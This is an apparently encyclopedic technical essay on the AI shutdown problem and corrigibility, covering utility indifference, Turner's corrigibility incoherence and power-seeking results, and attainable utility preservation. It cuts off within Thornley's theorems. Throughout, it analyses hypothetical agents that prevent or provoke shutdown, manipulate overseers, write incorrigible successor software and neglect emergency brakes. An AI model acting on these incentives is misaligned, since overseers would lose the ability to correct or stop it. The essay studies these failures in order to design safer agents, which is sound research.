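The size of $c$ makes no difference to an agent that has only $U_S$, because adding the same constant to every outcome leaves its preferences unchanged. In the combined function it matters a great deal. Before the press, the agent compares the pressed case with the unpressed one, and a larger $c$ makes the pressed case more attractive. Write $v(a)$ for the value of a first action if nobody presses the button, and $q(a)$ for the probability of a press after that action. Then

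$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = (1 - q(a))\,v(a) + q(a)\,c.$$

### Too little reward, or too much

Let $a^*$ be a default action with value $v^*$ and press probability $q^*$. A preventing action $a^-$ has a lower value $v^-$ and a lower press probability $q^-$, so an agent that takes it gives up some task utility to make a press less likely.

**Theorem 1.** If $c$ is low enough, the agent prefers $a^-$ to $a^*$.

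*Proof.* Subtracting the two expected utilities gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a^-] - \mathbb{E}[U; a^*] = (1-q^-)v^- - (1-q^*)v^* - (q^* - q^-)\,c.$$

Since $q^* > q^-$, this difference grows as $c$ falls, and it is positive exactly when

$$c < v^- - \frac{(1-q^*)(v^* - v^-)}{q^* - q^-}. \qquad \blacksquare$$

A causing action $a^+$ also has a lower value than the default ($v^+ < v^*$) but a higher press probability ($q^+ > q^*$).

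**Theorem 2.** If $c$ is high enough, the agent prefers $a^+$ to $a^*$.

*Proof.* The same subtraction shows that the agent prefers $a^+$ exactly when

$$c > v^+ + \frac{(1-q^*)(v^* - v^+)}{q^+ - q^*}. \qquad \blacksquare$$

An agent violates the requirement not to prevent a button press if $c$ is too low, and the requirement not to cause one if $c$ is too high. Soares and colleagues consider the second violation potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

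Suppose the default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the probability of a press is 0.5. The preventing action lowers that probability to 0.1 and the causing action raises it to 0.9, but each is worth only 9 if nobody presses the button. The agent then prefers the preventing action to the default if shutdown is worth less than $9 - 0.5/0.4 = 7.75$, and the causing action if shutdown is worth more than $9 + 0.5/0.4 = 10.25$.

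| Reward $c$ for shutting down | Default | Prevent | Cause | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | prevent |
| 7.75 | 8.875 | 8.875 | 7.875 | default or prevent |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | default |
| 10.25 | 10.125 | 9.125 | 10.125 | default or cause |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | cause |

When $c$ is between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent leaves the button alone because interfering would use up more utility than it gains. If each kind of interference uses up 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If interference uses up no utility, only $c = 10$ works, and the agent is then indifferent between all three actions. This meets the formal requirements, which only rule out an incentive to interfere, but nothing in $U$ stops the agent from breaking the tie by pressing the button.

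A large loss of utility doesn't always widen the range. Suppose the agent can take an action that guarantees the button is pressed but would be worth 0 if nobody pressed it. The agent never incurs this loss, because the button is always pressed, so the action is worth exactly $c$. At $c = 10$ it ties with doing the job properly, and at any higher $c$ the agent causes the press.

The theorems therefore rule out most values of $c$, but not all of them. Soares and colleagues choose the highest $U_N$ the agent can achieve if nobody presses the button. With that choice, we can rewrite the expected utility as

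$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = c - (1 - q(a))(c - v(a)).$$

No action can be worth more than $c$, and the action with the highest $v$ is worth $c$ whatever its press probability. An agent that maximises expected utility can therefore satisfy both bans in this model, so the bans are logically consistent. Thornley later extended the pattern behind the two theorems to a wider class of agents, under six assumptions that Thorstad sets out.

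The balance is hard to maintain because the designers would have to know in advance how well the agent can do, and this may change while it works. Suppose the reward for shutting down is fixed at 10, which is also what the agent expects from staying on. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 100 from staying on, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, but if its prospects fall to 1, it has a reason to get the button pressed. The designers therefore need a reward that adjusts itself as the agent's prospects change.

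### Utility indifference

Armstrong had already proposed such an adjustment in *Utility indifference* (2010). In his scenario, humans don't fully understand an AI's motives, and someone is ready to detonate explosives if it turns against them. A clever AI would first take control of the detonator. But if it expected equal utility whether or not the explosives went off, taking control would only complicate its plans, and it probably wouldn't bother. Armstrong wanted humans to be able to destroy the AI if it behaved badly, not to make it behave well.

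His method requires no understanding of the AI's utility function $u$, only the ability to modify it. Let $X$ be a random event that triggers the explosives if $X = 1$. For each possible history $E$ up to that event, let $U(E_1)$ be the average utility the AI expects if $X = 1$, and $U(E_0)$ the average it expects if $X = 0$. The new function leaves $u$ unchanged if $X = 0$ and replaces it with

$$u - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

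if $X = 1$. If the AI expects 2 from detonation and 50 otherwise, every outcome with detonation gains 48. The average after $X = 1$ is now $U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) = U(E_0)$, the same as after $X = 0$, so the AI gains nothing from a change in the probability of $X$.

Armstrong recommended using something like a quantum measurement for $X$, so that its probability stays constant. He also wanted to prevent the AI from discovering that $X = 0$ was impossible, since the compensating term would then require dividing zero by zero. He warned that an AI that improves itself might keep the compensating term but still undermine the term's purpose, for example by making defection more valuable in worlds where the event never happens.

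The 2015 version replaces the random event with the button press, which the agent can influence. It also allows richer observations, and a $U_S$ that depends on the first action, so that $U_S$ can penalise an agent for having built machines that nobody can stop. The combined function is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses,} \end{cases}$$

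with the compensating term

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

The first part of $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected if the shutdown button were not pressed, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

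After a press, the agent can no longer change $f$, which depends only on the first action. It therefore behaves exactly as if it were maximising $U_S$, and shuts down. Before the press, its expected utility in the pressed case is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1].$$

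This equals its expected utility if there is no press. The probability of a press drops out, so the agent ranks first actions only by $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$.

In the numerical example, the default action is now worth 10 and both kinds of interference are worth 9, however much they change the probability of a press. The agent would not give up even 0.001 units of task utility to change that probability. The wasteful action that made a press certain is no longer attractive either. It is worth 0 if it leaves any chance of no press, and if it leaves none, $f$ is undefined for the reason Armstrong gave.

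The compensation has to account for the agent's earliest relevant choice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent only the utility it would expect once it has reached the state where the button is. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 8 from that state, but 10 from a route that avoids the button altogether. Compensation of 8 makes it indifferent to shutdown after it arrives, but it still prefers the other route by 2. The 2015 function avoids this mistake in the three-step model because it calculates the compensation for each first action.

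### Successors and equipment that the agent neglects

The subtraction that makes the agent indifferent also removes its concern for what happens after someone presses the button. Suppose the agent on the construction site values machine software that ignores the shutdown command at 10 under $U_N$, and software that obeys it at 9.99. If someone presses the button, $U_S$ assigns −1,000 to machines that keep running and 0 to machines that stop.

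For the software that ignores the command, the compensating term is $10 - (-1{,}000) = 1{,}010$, so the agent expects $-1{,}000 + 1{,}010 = 10$ if the button is pressed. For the obedient software, it expects 9.99 whether or not the button is pressed. The agent therefore writes the software that ignores the command, and would do so even if the penalty were a million. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens for any gain in $U_N$, however small, and any loss in $U_S$, however large. This violates the requirement that successors and subagents obey shutdown commands.

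Arbital attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of $U_S$. Anything that makes shutdown go worse also increases the compensation, so the agent acts as if $U_N$ were its whole utility function. Freezing the compensation at its current value does not help if the agent makes several decisions, because it would then disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different value. If it can modify itself, it has a reason to prevent the value from changing.

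Equipment that serves only to shut the agent down has the same problem. If maintaining an emergency brake reduces task utility by 0.01 units a year, and the brake is useful only after the shutdown button is pressed, the agent will not maintain it. This violates the ordinary-language requirements to repair safety measures and to preserve the programmers' ability to shut the system down. *Human Control* lists this neglect among the known weaknesses of utility indifference, together with incorrigible subagents and a lack of interest in whether the overseer's instruction is correct.

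$U$ still gives the agent an incentive to shut down after the button is pressed, as required, but only in a technical sense. The agent then does whatever $U_S$ ranks highest among its remaining options. If the brake no longer works, stopping the machine may not be one of them.

### Choices made as if nobody will press

An agent that ranks first actions by $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$ behaves like a $U_N$-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. It can therefore choose badly even when it can't influence the press. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the overseers will shut the agent down tonight. It can start a long project worth 10 if finished and nothing if interrupted, or a short one worth 6 that it can finish today. The agent starts the long project, even though its expected value is 1 and the short one's is 6.

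Soares and colleagues accept that, on a suitable reading, this agent meets the requirement to otherwise maximise $U_N$, but they add that it does so in an undesirable way. A programmer who wanted useful work might reasonably say that it fails the requirement.

The consequences are worse if the agent can make the press depend on other events. In an example from the 2015 paper, the agent will see the result of a coin toss, which is worth 10 under $U_N$ for heads and 0 for tails. If it simply watches, it expects $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Now nobody and nothing presses the button only if the coin lands heads, so

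$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; \text{build the arm}] = 10.$$

The agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't change the coin's odds, but the compensation gives the agent as much utility after tails as if the coin had landed heads. An agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges to be shut down unless it wins can likewise treat the jackpot as certain. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise evidential decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they indicate as well as what they cause.

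Building the arm breaks the requirement not to cause a press. If an arm already exists that will press the button after heads, the agent has a reason to remove it, which breaks the requirement not to prevent a press. Similarly, an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down after very good news, by the measure of the flawed $U_N$, has a reason to change the programmers. An agent without access to its button might also commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment, so that the programmers press it.

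These results are consistent with the proof that the agent gives up no utility to change the probability of a press. That proof holds $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$ fixed while the probability changes, but the arm raises this expectation by changing which outcomes occur without a press.

Armstrong's random event prevents this trick, because the agent can't make a quantum measurement depend on a coin, but it doesn't remove the distortion. The compensating term makes the agent value each history as if $X = 0$ were certain, so the agent would accept a bet that wins it one unit if $X = 0$ and loses it everything it owns if $X = 1$, even if $X = 1$ has a 99% chance. Soares and colleagues report that a newer version of Armstrong's method, then forthcoming, still leads agents to take bad gambles.

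Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event riggable if the agent's policy can change its probability. The button and the measurement differ in this way. The paper illustrates the danger with a robot that is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at a concert and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Because humans check only 1% of its decisions, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks.

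One of their remedies rewards the robot according to who would have had a wristband if it had always checked identity documents. The robot can't manipulate this, and it stops handing out wristbands indiscriminately. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the remedy does not suit cases in which humans want to use the event for actual control. An agent with a shutdown button would respond to whether the button would have been pressed under some default policy, so it might ignore a real press and break the requirement to shut down. Another remedy preserves real control by tying the reward for drinks to the rare cases in which a human checks the customer's age, which the robot can't influence.

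Designers can also restore the agent's concern for shutdown by giving the two utilities fixed weights. In a version Arbital describes, the agent maximises 0.75 times its expected $U_N$ given no press plus 0.25 times its expected $U_S$ given a press. Because $U_S$ no longer cancels out, the agent has a reason to keep its successors shutdownable. But it still manages the news, by linking button presses to bad events. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent can arrange to press its button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then always misses when there is no press, and that case keeps its weight of 0.75 even though it has only a 1% chance of happening.

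### Manipulation that serves the task

These incentives all come from the button, but an agent may also manipulate people because doing so helps with its task. Suppose flattering the programmers is worth 11 under $U_N$, the default is worth 10, and flattery happens to make a press less likely. The indifferent agent flatters them, and would do so even if flattery had no effect on the button. This arguably meets all the formal requirements, but it breaks the ordinary-language ban on manipulation.

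*Human Control* gives an example in which the overseer prefers shutdown half the time. They request it exactly when they prefer it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they sometimes fail to request it even though they prefer it. The agent's reward directly favours manipulation, so a utility-indifferent agent manipulates the overseer and then obeys the resulting instruction. The overseer's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutdown would have given them 0.

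*Human Control* also proves that utility indifference produces appropriate shutdown behaviour under four conditions. When the agent pursues $U_N$ as if no shutdown request will come, it must remain able to obey one, and the overseer must remain vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever they should. Both instructions must also always be possible, and shutting down must never be harmful on balance. The first two conditions rule out the failures just described, so the result identifies environments in which such an agent is safe but does not make it safe elsewhere.

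### Whether the failures amount to an impossibility

Soares and colleagues prove that badly chosen rewards create incentives to interfere, and that their indifferent agent neglects its successors. They do not prove that the five requirements are inconsistent. About other designs, they say only that "it seems possible" that no simple combination of $U_N$ and $U_S$ of this form will work. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, since it would separate what an action causes from what is merely correlated with it. They expect the neglect of successors to be harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation itself.

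They also point out that even a perfect way of combining the utility functions would need a good $U_S$. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its machines at once, but if it has to dismantle everything first, parts of the agent may keep running for days.

The negative result extends trivially to every possible $U$ under one reading of the requirements. Suppose maximising $U_N$ "otherwise" means that the agent always picks the first action $a_1$ with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$. Then, apart from ties, an agent with any $U$ that meets this requirement makes the same choice as the indifferent agent. It builds the arm and writes the disobedient software. The designers have asked for this behaviour, so no formula that meets the requirement can avoid it. This argument fails on the looser reading of "otherwise", which prioritises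 shutdownable successors.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* derives a less obvious contradiction, from two conditions on the agent's preferences:

- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected $U_N$ than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it.
- Sane pure bets: if two actions lead to the same probability of a press, the agent prefers the one with higher expected $U_N$.

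The original example is about bets on a war, but the same numbers work for a shutdown button. The agent can behave reassuringly or alarmingly, and it can bet that the button will be pressed or that it won't. Two of the four combinations have a fee of 0.1.

| First action | $U_N$ if pressed | $U_N$ if not pressed | Chance of a press | Expected $U_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure, bet on a press | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
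| Reassure, bet against a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Alarm, bet against a press | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alarm, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The agent must prefer each row to the one above it. Sane pure bets requires this for the second and fourth rows, where the chance of a press stays the same and expected $U_N$ rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Weak indifference requires it for the third row, which is better by 0.1 with or without a press. But weak indifference also ranks the first row above the fourth, so the preferences form a cycle, and no agent with transitive preferences can satisfy both conditions in every situation. The 2015 agent violates sane pure bets because it looks only at the column without a press and chooses the third row, where its expected $U_N$ is 0.1.

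The proof is valid, but the five requirements don't clearly include both conditions. The sane pure bets condition makes the agent care about winnings under $U_N$ that arrive after someone has shut it down, whereas the 2015 list requires it to maximise $U_N$ only "otherwise". A reader of the proof questioned whether a corrigible agent should satisfy the condition. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence through careful studies, or faster with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. If people are equally unlikely to press the shutdown button either way, an AI that satisfies the condition prefers the virus.

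The essay concludes that a solution may still exist if it violates one of the conditions in a limited, harmless way. Researchers have continued to look for one, using compensating terms and related methods. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims that an agent built on indifference meets six requirements under stated conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to satisfy four of the five requirements from 2015, with an extension for the requirement about new agents.

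## Accepting every possible correction

Shutdown is a single correction, and designers know in advance what it involves. Changes of goal are harder to plan for, because the overseers may not yet know which change they will want. In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021), the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner studied agents that must accept many different changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky had called corrigibility "anti-natural" for coherent planners, and Turner could find no formal analysis of that claim.

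### The ten-step environment

Turner's agent starts in state B and acts for ten steps, moving between three states, A, B and C. A reward function, which serves as the utility function here, assigns a number to the state the agent is in at the last step. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

The overseers try to correct the agent right after its first action. If that action is "disable", the correction fails and the agent moves freely for the rest of the episode. Otherwise the agent must follow the overseers' policy from then on, and every route it can then take leads to A. The agent knows all of this in advance.

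Turner calls an agent weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do. A weakly corrigible agent may be indifferent between allowing the correction and disabling it, so it might still disable it. The 2015 condition that an agent have no incentive to prevent a button press requires only weak corrigibility.

Write $A_c$ for ending in A after a correction and $A_d$ for ending in A after disabling it, and likewise for B and C. An agent with reward function $R$ is weakly corrigible towards A exactly when

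$$R(A_c) \ge \max\{R(A_d), R(B_d), R(C_d)\},$$

and strictly corrigible exactly when the left side is greater.

### Why no fixed ranking of end states works

Suppose first that $R$ depends only on the letter, so that $R(A_c) = R(A_d) = R(A)$. Strict corrigibility towards A then requires $R(A)$ to exceed a maximum that includes $R(A)$ itself, which is impossible. An agent that wants to end in A can always disable the correction and go there on its own.

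This first contradiction depends on a detail of the environment and would disappear if a disabled agent couldn't reach the state the overseers chose. But strict corrigibility towards A would still require $R(A) > R(B)$, and strict corrigibility towards B would require $R(B) > R(A)$, and no reward function satisfies both. In terms of preferences, the agent would have to prefer A to B and B to A, so by transitivity it would prefer A to A.

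Weak corrigibility is possible, but only for an agent that is indifferent between A, B and C. The agent accepts a correction towards A only if $R(A)$ is at least as high as the other two rewards. Accepting corrections towards B and C requires the same of $R(B)$ and $R(C)$, so all three must be equal. Every policy is then optimal, including those that disable the correction.

Designers gain little by settling for one correction. An agent that accepts correction towards A already values A at least as highly as anything else, so the correction is redundant unless several end states tie for first. Turner considers it unnatural to have to balance the rewards that precisely, since corrigibility is meant to let people keep thinking about what they want.

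A reader of the essay illustrated the difficulty with a hallway where the agent should walk right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If someone flips the switch back and forth, the agent passes the same spot repeatedly in opposite directions. No function of the agent's position alone can increase in both directions. A function that also depends on the switch can, but it may give the agent a preference about the switch.

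### Rewarding the agent for having been corrected

The contradiction disappears if the reward also depends on whether the correction took effect. Suppose A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to an uncorrected agent, and each is worth $b$ more if the agent has been corrected. An agent facing correction towards C gets $1 + b$ if it accepts and 3 if it disables the correction and goes to A. With any bonus $b$ above 2, it is strictly corrigible towards all three states.

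In a second environment, the overseers leave the agent alone unless it manipulates them into correcting it. Without manipulation, the agent can earn 3. If it gets itself corrected towards C, it earns $1 + b$, which is again better whenever $b$ is above 2. So a bonus large enough to make the agent accept correction in the first environment also makes it manipulate its overseers in the second. The reward for shutting down in the 2015 model had the same defect when it was too high.

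Turner's general point is that a reward function over end states ranks them the same way however the environment works. If it ranks corrected states above all others, the agent will try to get corrected. If it ranks them equally with their uncorrected counterparts, the agent can't strictly prefer accepting every correction to disabling it.

A reader proposed a third label for an agent that nobody has corrected and that has not disabled anything. The designers can then give the disabled states the lowest value and use a compensating term, as in utility indifference, to make being corrected as valuable as being left alone. In the example, they would raise the value of being corrected towards C from 1 to 3 and set all disabled states below 1. The agent then has no reason to disable or provoke correction.

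Turner replied that manipulation still ties for best, so the agent might manipulate people anyway, which the reader had already granted. Suppose a human is about to correct the agent at the second step. At the first step, the agent could manipulate the human into making the same correction and erase the memory of doing so. Both courses end in the same state, so an agent that evaluates only end states must rate them equally, but a corrigible agent would leave the human alone. This objection is harder to answer than the problem with the bonus, because no choice of numbers for the end states can resolve it.

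### How many reward functions accept a correction

Turner also estimated how rarely accepting correction is optimal by counting rearrangements of a reward function. If only the letter matters and the three values are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to A, B and C. A has the highest value in two of the six, so accepting correction towards A is weakly optimal in a third of the rearrangements. If the reward also depends on whether the correction took effect, there are four outcomes: $A_c$, $A_d$, $B_d$ and $C_d$. Accepting is then strictly optimal in at most a quarter of the rearrangements. With $n$ letters, the bounds become $1/n$ and $1/(n+1)$, so with a thousand letters, accepting a given correction is optimal in at most about one rearrangement in a thousand.

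The first bound assumes that no two states tie for the highest value. With values 10, 10 and 0, A ties for the highest value in two of the three distinct rearrangements. If the reward is constant, the agent is always weakly corrigible.

The counting method comes from earlier work on why agents might seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that certain symmetries in an environment make keeping options open optimal for most reward functions. Turner quantified this result in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If one set of options contains $n$ separate copies of another, the larger set is optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the rearrangements of any reward function. Disabling the correction leads to three outcomes and accepting it leads to one, which gives the quarter.

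These bounds assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, or one extremely close to it, in a finite, fully observable environment with the right symmetries, and that it has enough time to reach every state. They also assume that the overseers' correction does not depend on what the agent does, which Turner regards as the most important assumption. If the correction varies with the state of the world, some available correction is more likely to suit the agent's original goal, so the agent has less reason to avoid correction. Instead, it gains a reason to steer the overseers towards the correction it prefers.

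The count also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although designers do not choose reward functions at random. When discussing the scaling result, Turner said he was not making claims about which variants people are likely to specify. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can therefore learn little from such counts about how an actual agent will behave. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had these values reversed. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most rearrangements of the values favour a crime, but this person is no more likely to commit one.

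Thorstad also shows that redescribing the environment can easily change the count. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Entering Dreamland is then optimal in most rearrangements. Turner's environment can be changed in the same way. If a corrected agent could choose among 97 distinguishable harmless end states, and an agent that disabled correction still had three, correction would be optimal in at least 97% of the rearrangements. Either designers can make agents accept correction by adding pointless variety, which seems unlikely, or the number of end states poorly predicts what agents will value.

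In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the count to agents that don't maximise reward. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, and call it retargetable if rearranging the settings can redirect its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has $n$ distinct counterparts that lead to the larger one, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set.

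Their main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a reward that weights the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. Only a key is available in the first room, and the other three items are elsewhere. At least three times as many rearrangements of the weights favour leaving the room as staying. Weighting items is closer to how people write reward functions than assigning an arbitrary number to every state, but the result is still a count of possible weights that doesn't consider which ones a designer would pick.

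Turner and Tadepalli also describe a procedure that is not retargetable because it makes the same choice at every setting. An agent could likewise have an adjustable task but always refuse to disable corrections, and the theorem would not apply to that refusal. We cannot determine by counting whether anyone can train such an agent.

### Preferences over whole trajectories

Turner's contradiction concerns preferences between end states, but the VNM axioms do not specify what counts as an outcome. An outcome can also be a whole trajectory. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, define

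$$u(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in trajectory } \tau \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ always gets 1, and no agent can get more, so $\pi$ is optimal. The policy "never disable a correction, and otherwise head for A" is therefore optimal for some utility function, and an agent that maximises this function satisfies all four VNM axioms. Turner's result shows that an agent can't accept every correction while maximising a fixed utility function of the end state alone, with the values of corrected and disabled states tied together. It does not show that an agent must violate the axioms to accept every correction.

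This way out is trivial because it works for every policy. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts the argument, which Rohin Shah had used to show that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. It is therefore no achievement for a corrigible agent to be VNM-coherent over trajectories. A designer wants a utility function that also makes the agent useful and, preferably, isn't just a list of approved actions.

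Turner discusses a better candidate than the all-or-nothing function. It gives 0 to any trajectory in which the agent disables a correction, and otherwise gives a positive reward for the end state. If A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1, an agent facing correction towards C gets 1 for accepting and 0 for disabling, so it accepts. The agent is strictly corrigible towards all three states, still prefers A when nobody corrects it, and gets no bonus for being corrected.

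Turner calls this a hacky prohibition. It rules out a specific bad action without any reasoning about what people would have wanted. It also still allows manipulation. Turner notes that manipulating people can still tie for the best option, and in some environments it is the single best option. If the agent can reach only B by itself, but people could take it to A by correcting it, it gains a point by talking them into the correction. The designers would then have to forbid every form of manipulation, which brings back the problem of defining it.

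One reader instead concluded from the proof that designers might need such prohibitions. On this view, corrigibility is a preference about the methods an agent uses, so it was unlikely to fit into a ranking of end states. The ordinary-language requirements of 2015 support this reading, because most of them concern how the agent treats its programmers and their safety measures while pursuing its goal. Turner's formalisation omits that information, except for a label recording whether a correction took effect.

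Even a whole trajectory may contain too little information to show whether overseers control an agent. Suppose one agent goes to A because the overseers tell it to, while another ignores them and was going to A anyway. Their trajectories can be identical, but the overseers control only the first agent, because it would have gone elsewhere if they had told it to. A single trajectory doesn't record what an agent would have done if told something else. Another reader therefore suggested utility functions over policies, which do contain this information. These are even more permissive than utility functions over trajectories, so someone would have to restrict them before they explained anything.

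### A reward that depends on the environment

Turner's own example of a way around the fixed ranking is attainable utility preservation. The method comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a paper that he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli and discussed on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast. The agent loses reward for changing its own ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with what that ability would have been if it had done nothing. If it ends in state $s$, and doing nothing would have left it in $s_0$, its final reward is

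$$R(s) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| V_i(s) - V_i(s_0) \right|,$$

where $V_i(s)$ is the most it could achieve from $s$ on the $i$-th of $k$ auxiliary goals, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The calculation of $V_i$ pretends that the episode continues after the last step, so it registers whether the agent can still move around.

Take three auxiliary goals, being in A, being in B and being in C, each worth 1 if the agent can achieve it. An agent that can move freely scores 1 on all three. An agent that a correction has locked into C scores 1 on being in C and 0 on the other two, so the average difference is 2/3. Let the task rewards be 3, 2 and 1 again, and let $\lambda = 6$, so that switching between these two conditions carries a penalty of $6 \times 2/3 = 4$.

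| If the agent does nothing | The agent's choice | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseers correct it towards C | Accept the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The overseers correct it towards C | Disable the correction, go to A | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Nobody corrects it | Go to A freely | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody corrects it | Get itself corrected towards C | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The agent accepts the correction when it comes by default and does not seek it otherwise. A fixed bonus could not produce both behaviours. Within each environment the agent maximises an ordinary reward function, but its ranking of end states changes between environments. It ranks being locked into C above being free in A in the first environment, and below it in the second. Turner thinks this works because the environment contains information about what people want. If they are about to correct the agent, doing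 nothing leads to the correction.

He does not consider the method a solution. It encourages the agent to allow shutdown in a fairly narrow range of cases, where doing nothing leads immediately to shutdown. His test environment is a small grid world in which an off-switch stops the agent after two steps unless the agent reaches a tile that disables the switch.

The method can fail when people correct the agent because of something it did, which is the usual reason for correcting a system. Suppose overseers would leave an idle agent alone, but respond to a move towards A by trying to lock the agent into C. Doing nothing would have left the agent free, so accepting the correction now incurs the penalty and gives it a total of −3. If it disables the correction and continues to A, it stays free and gets 3. The penalty that kept the agent from disabling the correction in the first environment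 now gives it a reason to do so. Attainable utility preservation is also part of the larger design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

### Reward functions and trained systems

In May 2023, Turner added a note to both the corrigibility essay and *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. He still considered their narrow technical claims correct, but called them "practically irrelevant to alignment" because they treat a reward function as the agent's goal and the agent as optimal. In most reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that updates a neural network. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever computations led it to do so. The robot may come to care about tidying, or about something else that accompanied the reward in training, and need not care about the reward itself. A footnote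 by Turner and Tadepalli makes the same qualification.

Others have defended studying optimal agents. Some training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy under suitable conditions, and one researcher replied that anyone whose proposal is unsafe at the optimum needs a good explanation of why training will stop short of it. Turner answers that meeting these conditions, which include trying every action, would kill a robot in the real world. In 2025 he softened part of his position, writing that he had not appreciated how pretraining on text could give a language model thoughts about reward early on, which later training might reinforce, and that the question is empirical.

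The note undermines using the 1/3 and 1/4 bounds as forecasts, because they are proportions of reward functions, not of trained systems. The contradiction still holds, because it requires only an agent with a fixed ranking of end states, wherever the ranking came from. Turner himself thinks the power-seeking theorems may still apply to the utility functions an agent uses internally when it plans. A trained system that planned by such a ranking could not be strictly corrigible towards both A and B. The ten-step environment cannot show whether training produces such systems.

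## Three theorems on shutdown and usefulness

Turner's contradiction applies to an agent with a fixed ranking of end states, and the 2015 theorems to an agent that maximises a utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wanted results for a wider class of agents. He starts from separate conditions on an agent's preferences, most of which look harmless, and proves that agents meeting them tend to interfere with the shutdown button. Designers can then check which conditions a useful agent could violate.

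Thornley's model describes an agent after training, so it contains no reward function. At each timestep the agent chooses an action. Its beliefs about which trajectories might follow an action form a lottery, which assigns a probability to each trajectory. The agent prefers one action to another exactly when it prefers the first action's lottery to the second's. Thornley also assumes that the agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available one, but he leaves open what it does when it has no preference.

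### The First Theorem: interference at no cost

In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent has three actions:

- Leave: the agent doesn't touch the button, and believes that someone will press it with probability $g$.
- Prevent: the agent tries to stop people from pressing the button, which lowers the probability to $f$.
- Cause: the agent tries to bring about a press, which raises the probability to $h$.

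If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise it carries on. The three actions change only the probability of a press. They use no resources and don't affect what the agent can do afterwards. For example, a robot might have to send its operators a reassuring, neutral or alarming message, where all three are equally long and have no other effects.

The First Theorem has six conditions. In the published version they have these names:

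- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep, and uses these predictions to evaluate its current actions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause.
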